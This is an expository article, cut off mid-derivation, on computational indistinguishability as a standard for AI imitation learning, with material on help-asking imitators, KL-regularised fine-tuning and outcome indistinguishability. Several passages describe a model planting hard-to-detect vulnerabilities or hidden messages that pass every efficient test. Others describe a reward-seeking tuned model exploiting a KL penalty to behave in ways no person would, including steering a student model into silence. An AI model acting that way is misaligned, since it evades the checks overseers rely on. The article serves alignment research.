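# Computational indistinguishability as the standard for imitating a demonstrator

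## What it means for an imitator to match a demonstrator

Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable when no procedure within a stated limit on computation can tell their samples apart much better than chance. Cryptographers introduced the notion in the early 1980s to define precisely what a good cipher should achieve, and learning theorists later adopted it as a standard for imitation. Here a learned system, the imitator, copies the behaviour of a person or process, the demonstrator. The most familiar imitator is a language model, which learns from a large body of human text to continue a passage the way a person would.

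A model often cannot copy a demonstrator exactly. Suppose a writer who has an encryption key writes an encrypted "yes" or "no" and then, on the next line, the decrypted word. A model without the key can only guess at the second line, and if the two words are equally common it will be wrong half the time. But a reader without the key cannot catch the mistakes. Whether the model imitates the writer well enough may depend on who has to rely on it, and on how much computing power, time and access they have for checking it.

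### Two conditional distributions

People do not always respond to the same situation in the same way, so an imitator has to copy a distribution of responses. Write $P(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the demonstrator takes action $y$ in situation $x$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ for the imitator's probability. For a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is what comes next. Both face situations from the same source. In this setting, *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) compares the pair $(X,Y)$, a random situation with the true response, against $(X,A(X))$, the same situation with the response of an efficient randomized algorithm $A$. Nobody can write $P$ down for human text. A corpus usually holds just one continuation of any long passage, so the imitator has to infer the rest of the distribution.

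In a toy example, a message asks whether a colleague is free at three o'clock. The demonstrator answers "yes" with probability 0.75 and "no" with probability 0.25, while the imitator answers each with probability 0.5.

A test, or distinguisher, is a procedure that looks at a situation and an action and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the gap between how often it outputs 1 on the two sources:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(T)=\bigl|\Pr[T(X,Y)=1]-\Pr[T(X,\tilde Y)=1]\bigr|,$$

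where $Y$ comes from the demonstrator and $\tilde Y$ from the imitator. The test that outputs 1 on "yes" has an advantage of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. In betting terms, if a fair coin decides which of the two wrote the reply, someone who uses this test names the right one 62.5% of the time. In general the success rate is one half plus half the advantage.

Statistical distance (also called total variation distance) is the largest advantage that any test can reach. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, gives it in two equivalent forms:

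$$\Delta(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_y|P(y)-Q(y)|=\max_S\,\{P(S)-Q(S)\}.$$

For the two repliers the sum gives ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, so the test above was the best one. In general, the best test outputs 1 on exactly those actions that the demonstrator takes more often than the imitator. With many situations, the distance is the average over them. The formula does not limit computation, so the maximum runs over every set $S$ of actions, including sets whose members would take longer than the age of the universe to recognise.

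### Measuring the gap by log loss

Language models do not train against tests. They train to give high probability to the text that people actually wrote, and the usual penalty is log loss: a predictor that gave probability $Q(y)$ to the outcome that occurred pays $-\log_2 Q(y)$ bits. The smallest average penalty that any predictor could achieve is the entropy of the demonstrator,

$$H(P)=-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y),$$

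which comes to about 0.811 bits for the colleague who says "yes" three times in four. The average penalty that the imitator pays is the cross-entropy,

$$H(P,Q)=-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 Q(y).$$

An imitator that always predicts 50/50 pays exactly 1 bit. The difference between the two is the KL divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

here about 0.189 bits. So cross-entropy equals entropy plus KL divergence. Since the imitator has no influence over the entropy, any training step that lowers the true cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

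KL divergence is the stricter of the two measures of distance. A small KL divergence guarantees a small statistical distance by Pinsker's inequality, $\Delta\le\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence in bits. In the toy case, this gives an upper bound of 0.256, and the true distance is 0.25. But a small statistical distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence. If the demonstrator says "no" once in a million replies and the imitator never does, the statistical distance is one millionth, but the KL divergence is infinite because the imitator gives zero probability to a reply the demonstrator sometimes makes.

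### Restricting the tests

Computational indistinguishability uses the same definition of advantage but considers only tests that run within a fixed computing budget. Given a small number $\varepsilon$, the imitator is computationally indistinguishable from the demonstrator if every such test has an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$. A claim of computational indistinguishability means very little unless it specifies both the budget and $\varepsilon$.

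Cryptographers usually state it for a whole family of distributions, one for each length $n$. In the version that Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, gives, two families are indistinguishable if for every randomized polynomial-time test $D$, every polynomial $p$ and all sufficiently large $n$,

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(X_n)=1]-\Pr[D(Y_n)=1]\bigr|<\frac{1}{p(n)}.$$

"Polynomial-time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. An advantage that falls below every $1/p(n)$ is negligible in the sense that an event with that probability stays rare even over polynomially many tries. Goldreich notes that polynomial time is a convention and that the theory works with other notions of feasible computation.

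The definition gives each test a single sample, but in practice an observer sees many. For independent samples, a standard proof that Goldreich describes, the hybrid argument, limits how much the extra samples help. Replacing ten demonstrator actions with imitator actions one at a time produces eleven sequences, from all-demonstrator to all-imitator. If some test separates the first sequence from the last with advantage $\delta$, the ten steps between them must account for all of $\delta$, so the average step contributes at least $\delta/10$. Someone with one action of unknown origin can then put it at a random place in such a sequence, fill in the other nine, and run the test, which gives an advantage of at least $\delta/10$ on that single action. So if no efficient test beats $\varepsilon$ on one sample, none beats $10\varepsilon$ on ten, allowing for the computation needed to fill in the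 other nine. The argument requires an efficient way to generate samples from both sources, and it requires the samples to be independent, which the turns of a conversation are not.

### Where the idea came from

Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, trace the view of learning as indistinguishability to the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to say which is which. The interrogator is a test with limited resources. Turing predicted machines that would leave an average interrogator with at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. In present terms, that is an advantage of at most 0.4 in distinguishing the two possible assignments of person and machine.

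The mathematical definition came from work on encryption. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) asked for a scheme in which an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and sees the encrypted message learns nothing about the original. According to Communications of the ACM's *Proofs Probable*, they were the first to ask what encryption is trying to accomplish. A public-key cipher, where anyone can encrypt, cannot meet their demand against an adversary with unlimited time, who could encrypt "yes" and "no" with every possible random choice and see which one produces the encrypted message. The encryptions of the two words therefore have a statistical distance of 1, so secrecy can only mean that no feasible test distinguishes them. In *Theory and Applications of Trapdoor Functions* (1982), Yao built a more general theory around the information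 that a feasible computation can extract. Goldreich credits all three with the concept of computational indistinguishability, and describes its underlying thesis as the view that it does not matter whether two objects are equal, only whether a feasible computation can detect a difference.

One of Yao's results settles the case of the encrypted answer. As Hu and Vadhan restate it, for a short response $Y$ to a situation $X$, no efficient algorithm can predict $Y$ from $X$ noticeably better than blind guessing if and only if no efficient test can tell the true $Y$ from a uniformly random one. If the cipher is secure and the two words are equally likely, nobody without the key can predict the decrypted word, so a model that picks one of the two at random passes every efficient test. That model does poorly by the other measures. Once the encrypted message is fixed, the writer's word has zero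 entropy, while the model's cross-entropy is 1 bit and its statistical distance from the writer is one half.

### A generator that is far from random and looks random

The gap between the two standards can be much larger than one half. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient deterministic procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that efficient tests cannot tell from truly random bits. Suppose the demonstrator tosses a fair coin 200 times and writes down the results. The imitator tosses a fair coin only 100 times, uses the results as the seed for a generator, and writes down its 200-bit output.

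There are $2^{200}$ strings of 200 bits, and the demonstrator produces each with equal probability. The imitator has $2^{100}$ seeds, and each seed gives one string, so it can reach at most $2^{100}$ of them. Consider the test that outputs 1 if some seed produces the string in front of it. On the imitator's strings it always outputs 1. On the demonstrator's it does so with probability at most

$$\frac{2^{100}}{2^{200}}=2^{-100}.$$

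Its advantage is at least $1-2^{-100}$, so the statistical distance is also at least $1-2^{-100}$, close to the maximum of 1. The KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator is infinite, because the imitator assigns probability zero to almost every string the demonstrator might write.

The obvious way to run the test is to try all the seeds, about $1.27\times10^{30}$ of them, which would take some 40 billion years at a trillion seeds per second. Stopping early hardly helps. If no two seeds give the same string, a search through $10^{24}$ seeds would find the right one less than once in a million attempts. A generator is secure if no cleverer test does much better than this. For a seed of fixed length, a cryptographer would state this with specific limits, for instance that no test running for $2^{60}$ steps has an advantage above $2^{-40}$.

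A generator that passes a fixed set of statistical tests may still fail a cleverer one. The Stanford notes *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* give the example of the linear congruential generator, which repeatedly multiplies a number by a constant, adds another constant, takes the remainder modulo a prime and outputs the last bit. It counts as a pseudorandom generator under the traditional definition, which requires only that a generator pass a fixed set of statistical tests. That definition is too weak for cryptography because an adversary can choose a test outside the set.

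Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. Goldreich explains in the primer that they exist if and only if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Most computer scientists believe it. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence at 96% on 24 November 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and then proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

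Particular hardness assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a quantum algorithm, found by AI, for the structured lattice problems behind some of the main ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. The algorithm is far faster than anyone had thought possible, though still impractical. As of 28 November, AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). Still, if an imitator is statistically far from the demonstrator and passes only because the test that would tell them apart is too slow, it can stop passing once someone finds a faster test, even though the imitator hasn't changed.

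Whether an imitator appears to match a demonstrator also depends on the observer. Goldreich illustrates this with a coin that Alice tosses while Bob tries to guess the result. Bob wins half the time, whether he guesses before the toss or while the coin is in the air. Instruments that record the coin's motion do not help him if he cannot process the readings before it lands. If the instruments are connected to a computer that can solve the equations of motion in time, he may win far more often. Similarly, the 200-bit strings look random to everyone except a person who knows the seed, who can recognise them by running the generator once.

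On one view, an imitator should match its demonstrator's full distribution to within a small statistical distance, because a difference that nobody can detect may still do harm. On a rival view, which theorists have developed under the name of outcome indistinguishability, it is enough that no efficient test can tell the two apart. The theory of pseudoentropy measures what an imitator that meets this second standard leaves unlearned.

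## The view that an imitator should match the demonstrator's full distribution

The case for the strict standard is that if an imitator is within a statistical distance Δ of the demonstrator, the probability of any event is at most Δ higher under the imitator. Suppose a programmer leaves an exploitable flaw in one out of every 10,000 programs, and a model copies the programmer to within a distance of 0.001. Then the model leaves such a flaw in at most 11 out of every 10,000 programs. This bound holds even if no reviewer could ever find the flaw, and nobody has to define in advance what counts as one.

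Computational indistinguishability covers only events that some efficient test can detect, and some harmful events escape all such tests. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give two examples: a long program can contain a planted vulnerability that is provably hard to detect from the code, and an image can carry a secret message that no inspection will reveal. A model that planted such vulnerabilities or messages could pass every efficient test. Requiring a small statistical distance between the model and the demonstrator rules this out, unless the demonstrator plants them too.

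With enough data, an imitator can sometimes meet the strict standard. Suppose the demonstrator's behaviour exactly matches one of a finite set Π of candidate models, and the learner picks the candidate with the lowest log loss on $n$ independent demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives the guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

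where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions over whole demonstrations. In the scaling used here, it is never smaller than the statistical distance. If each candidate takes a million bits to describe, about 14 billion demonstrations bring the distance down to 0.01, whether each one is ten words long or ten thousand. But the theorem counts demonstrations and ignores the work of searching through $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ candidates. It also assumes that every demonstration starts afresh.

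### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, did away with the fresh starts. Their imitator acts in a single continuing world, where it may be impossible to undo a mistake, and it learns as it goes. It works as follows:

1. The imitator begins with a finite or countable list of models of the demonstrator. Each has a prior weight, and the weights sum to 1.
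2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that gave the action a high probability gain weight. The imitator's own actions do not count as evidence.
3. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, and a smaller α keeps more models.
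4. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives. It acts on its own with these probabilities.
5. The lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action, and learns from the answer.

Suppose the colleague says "yes" with probability 0.75, and the kept models assign that answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The lowest probability any of them assigns is 0.5 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". The imitator therefore says "yes" on its own 50% of the time, says "no" on its own 10% of the time, and asks the colleague the other 40%. It would never ask if all the models assigned the same probabilities.

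As long as the true model is among those kept, the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's true probability of taking it. The imitator therefore never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would, and never takes one the demonstrator would never take.

An imitator that always asked would have this property too, so the theorem that matters next is the one that limits the asking. Write $\theta_t$ for the probability of asking at step $t$, $|A|$ for the number of possible actions and $w$ for the prior weight of the true demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues proved that

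$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Bigr]\le s,\qquad s=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Bigl(\frac{24}{w}+12\Bigr).$$

Because the sum over all time is finite, the frequency of questions must fall toward zero, although the total number may still be infinite. They also proved that the true model is kept forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. A designer therefore wants $\alpha$ to be well below $w$, but lowering $\alpha$ loosens the bound on questions.

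Their main result concerns bad events. Let $p$ be the probability that some event happens within $t$ steps when the demonstrator acts throughout. Let $q$ be the probability that it happens when the imitator acts, with the true model among those kept the whole time. Their proof gives

$$p\;\ge\; q\,\exp\!\Bigl(-\bigl(t^2 s/q\bigr)^{1/3}\Bigr).$$

If $p$ is zero then $q$ is zero, and as $p$ approaches zero, so must $q$, though it can do so extremely slowly. With two actions, $w=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, $s$ is about $4.8\times10^{15}$. Over a thousand steps, the inequality then limits $q$ only if $p$ is below about $e^{-17{,}000{,}000}$, so it doesn't limit $q$ for an event that the demonstrator would cause once in a trillion tries. In practice, the theorem is useful only for acts that the demonstrator would never commit.

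The imitator did much better in a simulation than the bounds guarantee. It stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and it chose among 531,441 models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests. No client quit in 20 runs. If the models start with equal weights, the theorem's limit for this case is about $2\times10^{50}$.

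All of this depends on the true demonstrator being on the list. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will differ from the person. The designer must also estimate $w$ to set α, and the world must respond to an action the same way whoever chose it. A list long enough to include a real person would be far too long to compute with.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a further problem in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that introduced the paper. Imagine $N$ equally weighted models that make definite predictions, only one of them correct, and $N$ decisions. On one decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action and only the correct model disagrees. On each of the others, a single wrong model disagrees with the rest. The imitator sees one model against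 $N-1$ every time and cannot tell which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask the demonstrator about all of them. The number of questions then grows like $1/w$, and Christiano guessed that for a human demonstrator $w$ is below $2^{-10^{14}}$. Cohen agreed about the worst case but thought it far-fetched, because most wrong models would make mistakes early and be ruled out. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule for deterministic demonstrators under which the number of questions depends mainly on how much weight the treacherous models have relative to the true one. Christiano accepted the sketch but gave significant probability to that ratio being $2^{100}$ or more.

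Later work looks for less demanding ways to act only where it is safe. The learner in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) acts alone in states that resemble ones it has already asked about, and asks a mentor elsewhere. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. The consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues uses several existing models and needs no demonstrator. It draws an output from one of $k$ models at random. The probability of accepting that output is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ failed tries, the sampler abstains. For every possible set of unsafe outputs, detectable or not, the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, and nobody needs to know which models those are. With $R=10$ and safe models that each go wrong once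 in a million times, the risk is at most one in 100,000. However, even harmless language models often give very different probabilities to the same text, in which case the sampler abstains most of the time.

### Staying close to the imitator instead

After a language model has learned to imitate text, companies usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, and add a penalty on the KL divergence from the original imitator. This penalty is meant to keep the tuned model from doing anything that the people who wrote the training data wouldn't do.

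Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this hope is misplaced. Suppose the demonstrator never deletes a log file, and the imitator does so once in a million times. The measure used in imitation training averages over the demonstrator's actions, so it puts the imitator only about a millionth of a nat away from the demonstrator. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The penalty instead averages over the tuned system's own actions. If the tuned system behaves exactly like the imitator, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite, because it sometimes deletes a log file and the demonstrator never does.

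Their main theorem shows how a reward-seeking system could exploit such gaps. It concerns an idealised imitator that treats every computer program as a possible model of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For any model that fits the data so far, some variant behaves identically until a certain unprecedented event, then pursues reward by any means. If it takes 20 extra bits of program to specify the event and the new behaviour, the variant has at least $2^{-20}$ of the original's weight. Past data cannot reduce that share, since the two have made the same predictions throughout. The imitator therefore gives the switch a probability of roughly one in a million. A tuned system that is certain to make the switch incurs a one-time KL divergence of about 20 bits, however long it pursues reward afterwards. More training data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events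 keep occurring.

No real language model is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested a weaker version of the idea on the open model Mixtral 8x7B. A tuned copy played a teacher, the original played the student, and the teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply scored 0.5 out of 1. When the teacher could diverge from the original model by 20 nats over a whole conversation, it used much of that allowance at the start to set up a pattern in which neither side said anything. Staying silent after that added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher managed this only some of the time. That limit lets a system always do something that the imitator does in about one of 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubted that teachers keep answering with silence in even that share of real conversations. The experiment supports the claim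 that a reward-seeker can push an imitator into simple behaviour that no person would show, while diverging little from it. It leaves open whether the policies with the highest reward are usually simple, as the theorem requires, because silence happened to be simple for other reasons.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one reader objected that a system able to extrapolate reward to a new situation could probably extrapolate normal behaviour there too. Another replied that reward extends further than behaviour, because someone might gladly reward a cure for malaria that came about by steps they would never have taken themselves.

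As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the divergence from the 2022 imitator that asks for help. As long as the true model is among those the imitator keeps, its probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's, so any system within a given KL limit of the imitator is within the same limit of the demonstrator. But nobody yet knows how to approximate that imitator with a reasonable amount of computation.

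A limit on statistical distance would not be an adequate substitute, even with a perfect copy of the demonstrator as the reference. A reward-seeker with an allowance of 0.01 can move 1% of the probability from ordinary actions to whichever action earns the most reward, which may be the most dangerous one. The strict standard limits how much the probability of any event can change, but the limit is additive, so it can allow a 1% chance of something the demonstrator would never do, which is a high probability for such an action.

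### Why the full distribution is often out of reach

Even where a close match would be safe, there may be no efficient way to find one. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) studies which distributions an efficient algorithm can learn from samples. The algorithm might produce a generator, which turns random bits into new samples, or an evaluator, which computes the probability of any given string. For some simple circuits, an algorithm can learn a perfect generator even though computing the probabilities is intractable. A language model is both a generator and an evaluator. Tewari (2025) explains in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* that such a model defines a full probability distribution and then draws from it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

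If one-way functions exist, some distributions that are easy to produce are hard to learn in either form. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a pseudorandom function, a keyed procedure whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, even after seeing many of them. The demonstrator writes down a random number $x$, followed by the function's output on $x$. An imitator sees thousands of these pairs, which contain enough information to work out the key given unlimited time. But an efficient imitator will almost never write a correct new pair, so its statistical distance from the demonstrator is close to 1. If it writes random bits after each $x$, no efficient test without the key can distinguish its pairs from the demonstrator's.

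Learning can be hard even when the demonstrator is much simpler. Kearns and colleagues considered a machine that writes random bits and tracks whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even. It then writes the answer as a last bit, but gets it wrong a fixed fraction of the time. Many researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can find the secret positions from such noisy examples. If so, no efficient algorithm can learn an accurate evaluator for these machines, and a language model that matched their distributions would have to be such an evaluator.

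Sometimes the order of writing prevents a model from matching the demonstrator's distribution. To produce the sentence "The prime factors of 8633 are 89 and 97", a writer can pick the two primes and multiply them before writing anything down. A model that writes from left to right has to commit to 8633 first and then factor it. Factoring a four-digit number is easy, but no efficient method is known for ordinary computers when the primes have hundreds of digits. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider the distribution of such sentences. If no efficient algorithm factors the product of two large random primes more than 1% of the time, then every efficient next-token model is at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the writer once the numbers are long enough. Such a model does not automatically meet the weaker standard of computational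 indistinguishability either, since a reader can detect wrong factors by multiplying them.

These are constructed examples, and nobody knows how much ordinary human text resembles them. But a learner's candidates will usually fail to include the true demonstrator simply because people are more complicated than the models of them. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that even if the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of only $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, next-token training can settle on one whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2H$, where $H$ is the length of the text. For $\varepsilon^2=0.0001$ and a thousand tokens, that is of order 0.1. A different method avoids this growth if computation is unlimited, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can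 avoid it altogether, even for a simple class of models.

### The robot that cannot stack quickly

When an imitator can't match the demonstrator exactly, it has to approximate, and which approximation is closest depends on the measure. Christiano illustrates this in *Against mimicry* with a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The person would presumably prefer that it stack them slowly.

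Let $r$ be the fraction of attempts on which the robot fails. If $r$ is below 1, the robot sometimes stacks slowly, which the person never does, so $D(\text{robot}\,\|\,\text{human})$ is infinite. At $r=1$ the divergence is $\ln(1/0.05)=\ln 20$, or about 3.0 nats, so the robot that minimizes it always fails, even though the person fails only 5% of the time.

Reversing the divergence does not solve the problem. $D(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{robot})$ is infinite for every $r$, because the robot never stacks quickly. A designer could make it finite by having the model give fast stacking a tiny fixed probability. But the log loss would then fall as $r$ rose, since the person's record contains failures but no slow successes, so training would again favour a robot that always fails.

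Christiano writes that always failing also makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the person. For statistical distance, that is not quite right. When $r$ is at least 0.05, the distance is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[0.95+(1-r)+(r-0.05)\bigr]=0.95,$$

and $r$ cancels out. A robot that always fails ties with one that fails 5% of the time. Below 5% the distance is $1-r$, which is slightly worse.

Now suppose the tests can depend on whether the blocks are standing at the end but not on how long it took. The best such test has an advantage of $|r-0.05|$, which is zero for a robot that fails 5% of the time.

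| Robot's failure rate | D(robot‖human) | Statistical distance | Best advantage when tests ignore speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 5% | infinite | 0.95 | 0 |
| 50% | infinite | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 3.0 nats | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Without the stopwatch, the robot stacks slowly and usually succeeds, which is close to what the person wanted. It also copies the person's 5% failure rate, which they presumably did not want. The tests determine which parts of the demonstrator's behaviour the robot copies, so whoever chooses the tests has to know what the robot is for.

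## The view that fooling efficient observers is enough, and why such an imitator exists

A designer who doesn't know which differences will matter can require the imitator to pass every test that uses no more than a fixed amount of computation. This requirement is weaker than closely matching the full distribution, which is often infeasible. *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) proved that every demonstrator, however complex, has an imitator of modest size that passes all tests of a given size.

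In each situation $x$, a demonstrator answers "yes" with probability $p^*(x)$ and "no" otherwise, and an imitator answers "yes" with probability $p(x)$. The size of a test or an imitator is the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes it. For every $p^*$, every size $s$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, there is an imitator of size at most a constant times $s/\varepsilon^2$ against which no test of size $s$ or less has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. This bound does not depend on the demonstrator's own complexity.

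Suppose a demonstrator answers each of the $2^{200}$ possible 200-bit messages by looking it up in a table that was filled in advance with coin tosses, one per message. No small program can reproduce these answers, and an imitator that tosses a new coin for every message disagrees with the demonstrator half the time. But a small test can contain only a tiny part of the table, so it cannot distinguish the table's answers from new tosses. Most demonstrators also have habits that a small test can detect, and the imitator has to copy those. The theorem guarantees that an imitator can copy them without being very much larger than the tests.

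Theorists call this result the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, after Szemerédi's regularity lemma in graph theory, which splits any large, dense graph into a small number of parts with random-looking edges between them. Trevisan and colleagues also show that if the demonstrator always gives the same answer to the same message, no program as small as the tests can have an average error much below half of the imitator's.

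### Outcome indistinguishability

A hospital's program may give a patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years. The patient will either survive or not, so nobody can ever observe whether 70% was right. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, proposed to judge such a program by the outcomes it would generate. Pick a patient at random, toss a coin that lands on "survives" with the predicted probability, and see whether any test in a chosen class can tell the result from what really happened. A predictor $p$ satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class $\mathcal{A}$ of tests if, for every $A$ in $\mathcal{A}$,

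$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x,y^*;p)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y;p)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $y^*$ is the real outcome for $x$ and $\tilde y$ is the one drawn from the predictor. This is the usual definition of advantage, with nature as the demonstrator and the predictor as the imitator. The $p$ after the semicolon stands for whatever access the test has to the predictor itself.

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the possible kinds of access with a medical board that audits the survival program. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome that is either real or drawn from the program's prediction, and it may have one of four levels of access:

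1. **Samples.** The board has only the files and the outcomes.
2. **Predictions.** It also learns what probability the program gave each patient in the sample.
3. **Queries.** It can run the program on any other patient, including invented ones.
4. **Code.** It can read the program.

For a language model, these would correspond roughly to reading its text, seeing the probabilities it gave each word, trying other prompts, and inspecting its weights. Queries help the board only if it can choose them after reading a file. Dwork and colleagues prove that a test with access to predictions gains nothing from a short summary of answers gathered beforehand, because a designer could have built the same summary into a test of the same size. Imitators that pass with query or code access also exist, though they may have to be far larger.

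The tests do not receive nature's true probabilities at any level. If they did, one very simple test would enforce the strict standard. Suppose every true probability is 0 or 1, and the test receives a real outcome $y$ together with a number $q$, which is either the true probability or the predicted one. The test outputs 0 with probability $|y-q|$ and 1 otherwise. It always outputs 1 when given the true probabilities, and when given the predicted ones it outputs 0 with probability equal to their average error, so its advantage equals the statistical distance between the predictor and nature.

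The case for stopping at outcomes is that an analyst with limited computing power can never refute a predictor that passes. Dwork and colleagues compare such a predictor to a scientific hypothesis that no feasible observation can falsify, and call it futile to look for nature's true model in observations alone. They also acknowledge a drawback, which is that a learner may end up with an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect. They wrote about prediction, fairness and auditing, with examples from medicine, lending and the courts, while Trevisan and colleagues wrote about computational complexity. Neither group claimed that an AI system is safe if it passes such tests.

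### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

When a test has only samples to work with, its advantage takes a simple form. Write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let

$$c(x)=A(x,1)-A(x,0).$$

This is 1 in situations where the test outputs 1 only for "yes", −1 where it outputs 1 only for "no", and 0 where the answer makes no difference. In each situation the imitator says "yes" too rarely by $p^*(x)-p(x)$, and this changes how often the test outputs 1 by $c(x)$ times as much. The advantage is therefore the absolute value of

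$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(x)\,(p^*(x)-p(x))\bigr].$$

An imitator passes if this average is close to zero for every $c$ that comes from a test in the class, meaning that its errors are nearly uncorrelated with every such $c$. This condition is called multiaccuracy. Fairness researchers arrived at it separately, and *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) notes that it is equivalent to the notion in the 2009 theorem.

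In work on fairness, the functions usually mark groups of people. For a group $S$, the test outputs 1 if the person belongs to $S$ and the outcome is positive, so $c$ is 1 inside the group and 0 outside. The test's advantage is the group's share of the population times the gap between the average true probability and the average prediction within the group. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe a loan classifier that is right about 99% of the majority but predicts that nobody in a certain minority will repay. The minority makes up 10% of applicants, and 40% of its members would repay, so the overall error rate is only about 5%. The test for this group has an advantage of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so a designer who set $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 would let the classifier pass. To protect small groups, $\varepsilon$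 has to be small compared with their share of the population.

A multiaccurate program can still make errors that a test can detect by using the program's predictions. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of survival, and a program gives half of them a survival probability of 1 and the other half a probability of 0, in no simple pattern. The program is multiaccurate because its average prediction is about right in every simple group. But a board that knows the predictions can use the test that outputs 1 when the outcome matches the prediction. Outcomes drawn from the program always match and real ones match half the time, so the test has an advantage of 0.5.

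Calibration excludes this program because it requires that, among patients who receive probability $v$, about a fraction $v$ survive. Multicalibration requires the same within every group in a chosen class. Dwork and colleagues prove that passing tests that receive the predictions amounts to multicalibration for a closely related class of groups. If the predictions are calibrated to within $\varepsilon/4$ in every group, no test has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The converse guarantee is much weaker. If the predictions are rounded into ten bins and the smallest group makes up 10% of the population, their proof guarantees calibration to within 0.1 only if every test's advantage is at most 0.0001.

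### Building the imitator out of tests

The proof that an imitator exists gives a procedure for building one. The procedure resembles boosting, a machine learning method that combines many weak predictors into a strong one.

1. Start with an imitator that says "yes" with probability ½ in every situation.
2. Look for a test whose advantage is greater than $\varepsilon$. Take its function $c$, with the sign reversed if necessary, so that $\mathbb{E}[c\,(p^*-p)]>\varepsilon$.
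3. Replace $p$ by $p+\varepsilon c$. Set any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no test in the class has an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$.

The imitator passes if the procedure stops, so it remains to show that it does. Trevisan and colleagues follow the average squared error, $\mathbb{E}[(p^*-p)^2]$. Before any clipping, a round changes it to

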